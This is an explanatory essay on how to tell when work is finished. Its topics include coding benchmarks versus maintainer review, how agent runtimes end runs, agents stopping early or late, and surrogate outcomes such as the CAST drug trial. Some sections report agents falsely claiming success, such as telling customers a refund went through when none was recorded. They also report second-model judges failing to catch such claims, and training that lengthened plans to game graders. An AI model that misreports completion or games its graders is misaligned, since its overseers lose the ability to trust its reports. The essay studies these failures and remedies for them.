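Software ought to be one of the easier cases, because programmers can test it automatically and open-source projects have maintainers, who look after the code and can accept or refuse changes. The benchmark in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI agent receives a description and the code from before the repair, then writes a patch, or proposed change to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes automated tests that the agent can't see.

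A patch can pass automated tests even if no maintainer wants it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which this happened often. In METR's study of March 2026, four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each patch, they either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. Patches that failed the automated tests counted as refused.

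Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so as a baseline the four also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, meaning accepted into the code. They accepted only 68% of them. The researchers divided the agents' merge rates by this figure, so that 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with about 35 points before it. Some of the agents' patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, which the tests were meant to detect.

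The 24-point gap is not an estimate for current models, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. The researchers asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favoured the agents. There was some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but it nearly disappears if one counts only the models that led the field when they were released. The gap shows how much the tests left out, and the researchers expected that better instructions could close part of it.

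The 68% figure is for 47 patches that the projects had all once accepted, so even experts on one piece of code do not apply a single fixed standard. Writing the standard down would make decisions more consistent, but someone would first have to choose whose standard to use.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

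The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. In one case, the description mentioned one issue with a function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three. The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 found them difficult. That is about 82 faulty problems, or at least about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark.

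OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model supplied the setting's name from information about a later version of the software. Such a pass may show little more than that the model had memorized the answer.

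The company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the auditors found misleading descriptions and tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that models passed anyway.

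OpenAI attributes many of these faults to how the tests were written. Developers had written them to check one specific change, often after a long discussion between contributors and maintainers. Like Simon's architect and client, they had partly worked out what "done" meant as they went, but the description given to the AI agent left out most of that discussion.

### Writing down what a maintainer would accept

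Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to put the maintainers' judgement into writing. Lu and colleagues report that for the first version of its benchmark, FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and lesser points of quality. Patches are scored on these criteria rather than on the agent's own report that it has finished. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

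Some criteria are ordinary tests. A language model can adapt these tests to the patch before they run, so that a good patch doesn't fail over the name of a function. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. For qualities such as readability, a language model grades the patch against written instructions. Whoever writes the criteria also tries to get a passing score with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then writes an unusual but valid solution to make sure it passes.

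One task asks for a new function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user would see exactly the same text either way. The patch still failed, because if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will not. The maintainer's idea of "done" included the ease of future work on the program, which no test of its present output can measure. (SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, examines such later costs.)

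Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a newer version in October, with larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more weight on requirements the instructions don't state. If a user reports a bug that also exists in a sibling part of the code, the agent should find and fix both. This comes close to what OpenAI counted as a fault, a hidden test for something the description doesn't mention. Telling the two apart again takes judgement about whether a competent worker could have inferred the requirement from the instructions and the code.

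At its launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a comparison Anthropic published in November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at very high effort, so the gap between them may not reflect ability alone. Fable's score also isn't the share of its patches that maintainers would merge, because a patch that clears the blockers can still lose points on quality. The share that cleared them was at least 49.1% and probably higher.

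Models have also done poorly outside this benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models don't train on them, so outsiders can't audit it the way OpenAI audited the older benchmarks. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but in *FrontierCode 1.1* it labels FrontierCode "Not enough info".

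Spending 40 hours per task makes sense for a benchmark, which can use the same criteria to grade many models, but few projects could spend that long describing a single repair. The people writing the criteria could also study a finished solution, which someone ordering new work doesn't have. Even then, the reference solution differs from the original project's patch in 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, and reviewers often found subtle cases that the original had missed.

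## Can an AI agent tell when its task is finished?

Even when a task has a written success criterion, someone has to notice that the work meets it so that the work can stop. When an AI agent works unattended, this is often left to the agent.

### How an agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by an ordinary program called the runtime. The runtime gives the model the task and the history so far. The model usually replies with a tool call, for example to run a command or look up an order. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. After each round, something has to determine whether the loop continues.

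*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys 17 widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build such loops. The examples in the table come from this survey.

| Signal | How it ends the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | The runtime finds an agreed phrase in the reply, or treats a reply with no tool request as final | OpenAI's Agents SDK stops at a reply of the expected type with no tool request |
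| A completion call | The model uses a tool that exists to end the run | AutoGPT's original loop has a "finish" tool |
| A hard limit | The runtime counts rounds, time or money | Microsoft's Semantic Kernel stops after five rounds by default |
| An external check | Something other than the working model tests a condition | Dify stops when a condition set by the developer holds |

In 13 of the 17 frameworks Wang and colleagues examined, a run normally ends on a signal from the model, either a statement or a completion call. In three others, the runtime determines when to stop, and the documentation for the last one does not make clear how a run ends. The frameworks were chosen for variety, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate for all agents, but the practice is clearly common.

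Ending a run whenever the agent replies without requesting a tool can produce misleading records. The coding agent OpenHands marks such a run "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task. An agent that pauses halfway to make a remark gets the same status, although the program has a separate status for runs that are stuck.

Developers sometimes forget to set a hard limit, or put it in the wrong place. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, in 47 projects. In one of these loops, the program calls the model again whenever the model's last response included a web search request, and each search makes the history longer. The loop usually ends, but only because the model eventually produces a response without a search request. The scan could find only faults visible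 in the code, so 68 is a minimum.

### How accurately models report their progress

If a model's signal ends the run, the model must be able to track the task's progress. Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They added one instruction telling the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages.

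- The agent is still gathering information.
- It is ready to act but has changed nothing yet.
- It has changed something, but the task is not done.
- Nothing remains to be done.

To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checked its state before looking at the model's tag. A task counted as complete once the environment met the benchmark's conditions. For 20 tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a human. Until something in the environment changes, its state is the same in both stages, so either tag counted as correct.

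Four of eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks usually left out the tag. Four successive OpenAI models all usually included it, and their results show how the errors changed from one model to the next.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct at completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
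| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

When the older models gave a wrong tag in the middle of a task, they usually named a stage they had already left. Less often, they declared the task complete too soon. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes mid-task but missed more than half of the completions. The gap was smaller for two other recent models. Claude Opus 5 was right 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% at completion, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.1% of the time mid-task and 63.8% at completion. Whenever these three models gave a wrong stage for a completed task, they named an earlier one.

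The models ran with different reasoning settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of newer training. The two newest OpenAI models also wrapped some or all of their replies in a data format that the original tag reader rejected, so their figures were calculated after removing the wrapper. With the wrapper in place, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, and a runtime that relied on the tags would have received no usable information from them.

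GPT-6 Astra's failures to report completion may be less serious than they look. It never reported completion in the 18 cases where it had handed the customer to a human, nor in the 42 others where the customer had not yet written something like "fixed" or "thanks". All 65 of its correct reports came after such a message. A help desk worker who waits to hear that the phone works before closing the case is doing the job properly, so the failures may reflect different definitions of "completed". Wang and colleagues found these messages by matching keywords, and they do not claim that caution explains the failures.

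Another of their experiments points to a similar ambiguity. In scripted conversations with one step left, they removed the tool for that step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to done. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do themselves. In a system of many small services, each could truthfully report this while the whole job was unfinished.

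### Stopping too early, stopping too late and claiming success falsely

An agent stops too early if it quits while it could still do useful work on the task, and too late if it continues after completing the task or after finding good evidence that it can't. Falsely claiming success is a separate error in what the agent reports. It often accompanies an early stop, but an agent can also try every useful option, fail, and then report success.

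An agent can stop early without making a false claim. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gave agents whole research tasks, and one model, Qwen3.7-Max, ended its run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code. It accurately reported that it had completed the first stage and was ready for its next instruction, but none was coming.

One remedy for an agent that stops too early is to send it back to work. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a user can state a completion condition, and a model checks after every turn whether it has been met. If it hasn't, the agent starts another turn, unless the checking model judges the goal impossible. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises using definite conditions, such as a number of tests passed, and capping the number of turns.

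Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early because it was nearing the limit on how much text it could take in. The company's engineers restarted it with a fresh context, and they cite this as an example of a fix that can go out of date as models improve.

In a trial by Wang and colleagues, the runtime tracked whether scripted tasks were complete and prompted the agent to continue if they weren't. Agents completed 81.1% of runs when the prompt also told them to use default values for missing information, but only 40.8% when it didn't. Knowing that the task was unfinished helped little if the agent was still waiting for an answer from the user.

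Late stopping needs different remedies. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses, where an agent sees through a camera and has to report when it has finished. An agent might switch on the lamp as asked and then keep walking around. The researchers scored the state of the house separately from the final report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the required state in almost the same share of episodes (40.4% and 39.9%), but their scores were 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting anything. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a missed termination as activity after an agent's final answer, so its definition would not cover these episodes, which had no final answer.

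Agents can also persist with a task that has become impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software to repair and then broke the working environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. Where only outside help could fix the problem, the agents had seen enough to know this after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs reached the 80-step limit. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. Even without the tool, the agents could end a run by submitting unverified work.

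The new tool also caused some early stops. In ten runs, the agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Sending agents back to work can instead make them stop too late, since a task that has become impossible will never meet its completion condition. An agent therefore needs some way to give up as well as a check on whether it has finished. A hard limit guarantees that the agent eventually stops, but it can cause an early stop if it is set too low. The right limit depends on how bad it is to stop too early compared with too late.

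### Why a second opinion may not catch a false claim

A false claim of success is harder to notice than a run that never ends. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failures, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the agent claimed success in 3% of the failures. This suggests that independent checking helps, though telecom was the only domain with such a check and may differ in other ways.

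A second language model that reads the record can be a weak check. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, none scored above 0.64, even with the full task specification. They took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better.

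But even a better judge cannot assess results it has no evidence of. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent made changes whose value depended on simulated users it could not observe. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result was no better or was worse. A separate judge read the complete work and every change, yet 44% of the cycles it accepted had made things worse. The judge made no false acceptances on another task, where success was visible in the work itself. This was a small pilot with one agent, but the contrast is what one would expect, since a judge can read a program's test results in the record but cannot tell from it whether customers will like the program.

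One remedy for false claims of success is to let an agent end a task as "done" only if a check has run and passed, as in *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026). On a set of software repairs, false claims fell to 0.67%, from 33.7% with an earlier design. If the check never passes, the run stalls, so the agent still fails but doesn't report success.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar rule to questions that an agent answers by looking up data. In its method, Evidence-Carrying Termination, the agent can propose to stop, but an ordinary program decides. The method has four steps, illustrated here with the task of reporting a shop's total sales for March.

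1. Before the run, someone writes a trusted contract, which the agent cannot change. It lists every required answer, the shop and dates the data must cover, the calculations allowed, how many pieces of evidence each answer needs, and the tolerance for rounding.
2. During the run, a program called an adapter keeps an evidence ledger, with a receipt for each tool call. The receipt records the tool, digital fingerprints of the request and the response, where in the response the value appears, whether the call succeeded, and what the data cover.
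3. To stop, the agent submits a certificate. For each answer it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from them to the value. The certificate also carries fingerprints of the task description and the ledger, which tie it to this particular run.
4. A deterministic program, with no language model in it, checks the certificate. It confirms that the fingerprints match, that no required answer is missing, and that every receipt exists, records a successful call and covers the right shop and dates. Then it repeats the calculation. If everything agrees, the agent may stop. If anything fails, the run continues, with a code for the reason.

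If the receipts show sales of 40, 35 and 50, a certificate for 125 passes and one for 135 fails. The certificate for 125 would also fail if one of the receipts were for April.

Liu compared Evidence-Carrying Termination with a controller that used a less strict check and a language model that read the full record, on 22 synthetic tasks such as lookups, totals and comparisons over time. Each task was run three times from a point where the evidence was incomplete. In these 66 runs, the controller stopped before it had support for its answer 40 times, the language model did so 18 times, and Evidence-Carrying Termination never did. In another 66 runs where the evidence was already complete, the language model failed to stop in 21, while the other two designs stopped in all of them.

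The zero is expected, because the program exists to refuse such stops. The more informative result is that the refusals did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Across both sets of runs, agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 under the new method and 92 of 132 under the controller. All 66 runs with complete evidence ended properly under both, so the 66 that started with incomplete evidence produced 31 supported answers under the new method and 26 under the controller. In the other 35, the new method mostly replaced an unsupported answer with no answer. That is an improvement if someone would have relied on the unsupported answer, but it leaves the task unfinished.

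The check added an average of 0.9 decision turns, 4,653 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a US cent per run. These figures come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, doing small tasks with made-up data. The allowed calculations are also limited to a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings, which would not cover judging whether a translation reads well.

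Above all, a certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer under the contract. If the adapter records false data, the program can approve a false answer. If the shop's owner wanted sales after refunds and the contract doesn't mention refunds, the agent can submit a valid certificate for the wrong figure. Someone else has to get the contract right, and it is difficult to define "done" in advance. Also, the contract can require only evidence that the agent can obtain before it stops, such as the March sales figures, but not proof that March's customers will come back.

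## How can work be judged when its result comes late or never?

A shop can count its March sales on 1 April, but it has to wait to learn whether March's customers will come back. In many tasks the result that matters arrives after the work has to end, and in some it never arrives. There are four common reasons:

- The outcome comes late. A job-training course is over within months, but its purpose is to keep people in work for years.
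- The outcome has other causes as well. A team redesigns a shop's loyalty scheme, and fewer customers leave in the same quarter that a rival raises its prices.
- The outcome is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A security team blocks a malicious email, and nobody sees what the recipient would have done with it.
- Nobody will observe the outcome. A volunteer on an anonymous helpline advises a caller who never rings again.

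A task can have several of these problems at once. The training course's result also has other causes, because some of the trainees would have found jobs without it.

### Surrogate measures

A surrogate measure is an early observation that stands in for an outcome that comes late or is never seen. For example, cancer researchers look at whether a tumour shrinks because survival takes years to measure. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome, which is a stricter condition than correlation between the two.

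He proposed a condition that secures this. Write W for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. In simplified form the condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

In words, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had tells us nothing more about the outcome. (Prentice's own version concerns the rate of deaths or illness at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then.) The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. If the condition holds in a randomized trial, the average outcome in each group is

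E[Y | W] = the sum over all values s of E[Y | S = s] × P(S = s | W)

The treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can change the average outcome only by changing how often each value of the surrogate occurs.

Whether the condition holds depends on the treatment as well as the measure. Prentice suggested that smoking records might be used to compare educational programmes for preventing lung cancer, but not preventive drugs, because a drug could work without changing how much anyone smokes. He was fairly pessimistic about how often the condition would hold. In one large trial, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected.

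When the condition fails, the surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose 10% of patients with an irregular heartbeat die within a year, and 5% of those without one. A drug cuts the share of patients with an irregular heartbeat from 80% to 20%. Judging by heartbeats alone, we would expect deaths to fall from 9% to 6%. But if the drug's toxicity kills a further 5% of patients, whatever their heartbeat, deaths rise to 11%.

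The paradox can also occur without a side effect. A security team judged on the number of unpatched computers might put off work on the two servers that hold customer records to make time to patch 90 office laptops. The risk then goes up even though the count goes down, because the team fixed the machines that mattered least.

Since at least 2007, statisticians have been working out conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox, according to a short review in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, instead estimate how likely the paradox is. They start from an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and estimate how often a new study that measures only the surrogate would be misleading if the relationship between the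 two had shifted. The estimate depends on how large a shift they allow for, which can't be determined from the new study's data.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have early, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with these beats have a higher risk of sudden death, and some drugs suppress the beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs should save lives. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning. Many thought the drugs so obviously worked that even testing them against a placebo would be unethical.

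A few doubters got their trial. NIH's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the record of its design, describes a pilot study of 500 patients that began in 1982. The pilot showed that a trial was practical, but it was too small to measure an effect on deaths. The full trial of encainide, flecainide and moricizine began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a planned 4,400 patients.

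Patients first took the drugs openly, while doctors looked for one that suppressed their extra beats. Only patients in whom a drug suppressed this surrogate went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached this stage (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

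After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that April. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients and gives these deaths:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
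| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths. They also found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, so a doctor who watched for those as well as the extra beats would still have missed the danger.

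The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

Doctors in ordinary practice had little chance of noticing the harm. According to NIH, about 8 to 15% of heart attack survivors die in the following year, so a death rate of 8.3% in ten months among treated patients would have looked normal to a doctor who couldn't compare it with the 3.5% in the placebo group.

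### The surrogate index

A single surrogate may capture only part of what a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome, then estimate the treatment's effect on that prediction. The method needs one dataset from an experiment that has only the early measures so far, and another from people whose early measures and late outcome are both recorded. The second dataset doesn't need to include whether people had the treatment.

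Suppose a shop wants to know whether a welcome offer raises what new customers spend over three years. In the records of older customers, each order in the first month goes with $40 more spending over three years, and each complaint with $100 less. The shop gives the offer to a random half of its new customers. A month later, those with the offer have placed 1.5 orders each on average, against 1.2 for the rest, and made 0.14 complaints, against 0.10. The estimated effect per customer is

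40 × (1.5 − 1.2) − 100 × (0.14 − 0.10) = 12 − 4 = $8

The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold (and the prediction formula is a good one).

- Unconfoundedness: apart from characteristics recorded beforehand, nothing that affects the results also affects who gets the treatment. Choosing customers at random guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together. It would fail if the offer only led customers to place orders in the first month that they would otherwise have placed in the second.
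- Comparability: people with the same early measures have the same late outcomes in both sets of data. It would fail if a cheaper rival had opened since the older customers joined.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work each quarter by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside records and tried to predict this figure from the early ones. They built the index from data on the employment, earnings and welfare payments of 13,725 people in three other places.

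| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far, in points | Effect predicted by the index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The early gains faded, so assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last would have led to a prediction of 11.7 points, almost twice the actual nine-year effect of 6.4. The index allowed for the fading, and its estimate was within 0.3 points of the actual effect.

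This is a good result, but it depends heavily on the assumptions, which the researchers could check because they had the full records. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed the check but comparability failed. People in Riverside ended up with slightly less work than people elsewhere with the same early record, but the difference was only 1.1 points and had little effect on the result here. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

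An organization with only early data on its own programme can't run these checks, so it wouldn't know that six quarters is enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. The method was less accurate in nine long-running trials in development economics, where surrogate indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average.

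An index can also stop predicting the final result once people choose treatments in order to raise it. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. But a clickbait advertisement brings many clicks and few sales. Adding the time people spend on the site makes the index harder to game, but an AI system that tries thousands of advertisements and keeps the highest scorers will tend to find the remaining weaknesses.

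### When success means that nothing happened

The arrhythmia drugs were supposed to prevent deaths, and researchers could tell only from a comparison group that the drugs caused them. The same difficulty affects any work meant to prevent something.

When an event has a low base rate, meaning it is rare among similar cases, a clean record may prove little. Suppose 2% of similar companies suffer a serious breach each year. A company that buys a useless security service still has a 98% chance of a clean first year and, if the years are independent, about an 82% chance of ten clean years. The company can't tell from this record whether the service did anything.

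A comparison group gives better evidence, but it has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a service cuts the breach rate from 2% to 1%, a study would need to follow about 2,300 companies with the service and as many without it for a year. The companies that get the service should be chosen at random, since those that choose to buy security may be unusually careful, or may have just been attacked. The study can also count only the breaches that someone discovers, so a service that is good at finding intruders could make its clients look worse. Even a perfect study would show only the average effect, not which attacks the service prevented.

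When a year brings too few incidents to judge a security team's work, the team can run deliberate tests. It can commission a penetration test, or take some of the emails that its filter has blocked, make them harmless and deliver them anyway. If 3 of 50 recipients click, the 1,000 emails blocked that month would have led to about 60 clicks, though with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 165. This test estimates how many clicks the filter prevented, but not how many breaches, and it covers only the kinds of attack the filter already recognizes.

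### Papers recognized decades later

In research, the usual early measure of a paper's importance is how often other papers cite it in its first few years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that this would misjudge, among more than 22 million that had at least one citation. They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient". Let cₜ be the number of citations in year t after publication, and draw a straight line ℓₜ from the paper's first year to its peak year. The coefficient is

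B = the sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from publication to the peak

If a paper's yearly citations grow by one a year, from 0 to 10, they follow the line exactly and the paper has a B of 0. If it instead gets no citations for its first ten years and then 10 in year ten, it has a B of 45.

A 1906 chemistry paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption in solutions has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, an early account of what statisticians now call principal component analysis. Citations of the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen began to rise sharply in 1994. Of the 1,000 top-scoring papers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field, so a panel of experts in the original field might have been no better a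 guide to their value than the citation counts were.

Ke and colleagues found that such papers and ordinary ones lie on a continuous range. They take this as evidence against using short-term citations to measure impact. It is weaker evidence against using them for a typical paper, since the vast majority of papers had low scores, and nearly 90% had already passed their peak and declined sharply. Early citation counts are misleading mainly for a minority of papers that includes some very influential work, which is one argument for funding research over long periods. Citations are only a proxy for scientific value, and Ke and colleagues could not use them to identify important papers that nobody has noticed yet.

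### Training AI on outcomes nobody can check soon

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A program can score a mathematical answer at once, but testing a research plan may take months of experiments. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, therefore scored the plan itself. A language model extracted a research goal and a rubric from each of a set of published papers. The rubric listed ten things that a good plan for that goal must include. The model in training wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the same model used the rubric to grade it. An item passed only if the plan included it and the relevant part of the plan followed seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and overlooking no flaws. The reward was based on the share of items that passed.

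Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and checking rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, and approved 84% of the rubric items. When a panel of other AI models graded the plans, scores rose by 12 to 22% in relative terms, including on medical research.

These results measure only how good the plans looked to experts and graders, since nobody carried the plans out. A rubric drawn from one paper may also penalize a good plan that takes a different approach. Early in the project, training made the plans much longer, because a long plan is more likely to cover every rubric item and AI graders tend to favour length, so the researchers had to impose a strict length limit. This was a mild case of a surrogate measure improving for the wrong reason, and they noticed it because length is easy to see.

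Another approach is to train on past events whose outcomes are now known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast events such as elections and court decisions, showing it only news published before a cutoff date. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. If the forecast probability was p, the reward was log p if the event occurred and log(1 − p) if it didn't, which penalized confident mistakes far more than cautious ones. Over many events, a forecaster scores best under this rule by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each event.

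Training on 5,120 such questions improved the Brier score of the model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and result. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. The trained model also did better than one about seven times its size. But forecasting is a favourable case. The events resolved within days or weeks, the researchers discarded questions whose answers were unclear, and a forecast doesn't change the event it predicts. If a company follows a model's advice on a merger, nobody can observe how the company would have done otherwise.

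Simulation can supply a result when the real one comes late or never. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) restores a simulated business to the same morning several times, so that different decisions face the same chance events. People who rate a chatbot's advice right after a conversation may reward it for raising their hopes, so *RLHS* (2025) first shows the evaluator a simulated result of following the advice. The rating can then reflect consequences, but only those the simulation gets right.

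### Closing a task provisionally

If the outcome will be known eventually, the work can end now and be scored later. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this every day with forecasting agents. At 20:00 it collects questions that should resolve the next day, and it stores the agents' attempts without a score, so nothing has to keep running until the answers arrive. The next day it looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and uses the completed records to train the model.

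The same arrangement works over longer periods. The shop can end its test of the welcome offer after a month, pay whoever ran it, and record the prediction of $8 per customer. It also has to keep the list of which customers got the offer, name someone to compare their spending in three years, and set a date after which the verdict is final, so that the task has a definite end. If the prediction is wrong, the shop can correct the weights in its index or start a new, bounded task to fix the offer. The AI service that ran the test doesn't need any memory of it, as long as the records are kept somewhere else.

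FutureWorld drops any question it can't resolve, which is reasonable for training but risky as a general rule. If the customers who disappear from the shop's records are mostly the unhappy ones, leaving them out will make the offer look better than it was. Acting on the provisional verdict can also destroy the evidence needed for the final one. For example, once every company has installed a new defence, there is no comparison group left.

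Reopening a case can correct a judgement, but it can't help patients who have died, so a provisional verdict is a poor basis for irreversible decisions. The organizers of the anonymous helpline will never learn an outcome that could lead them to reopen a case unless they follow up with callers. At best, they can ask some callers for permission to ring back in a month, which gives them late outcomes only for those who agree.

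## When should work stop if nothing marks the end?

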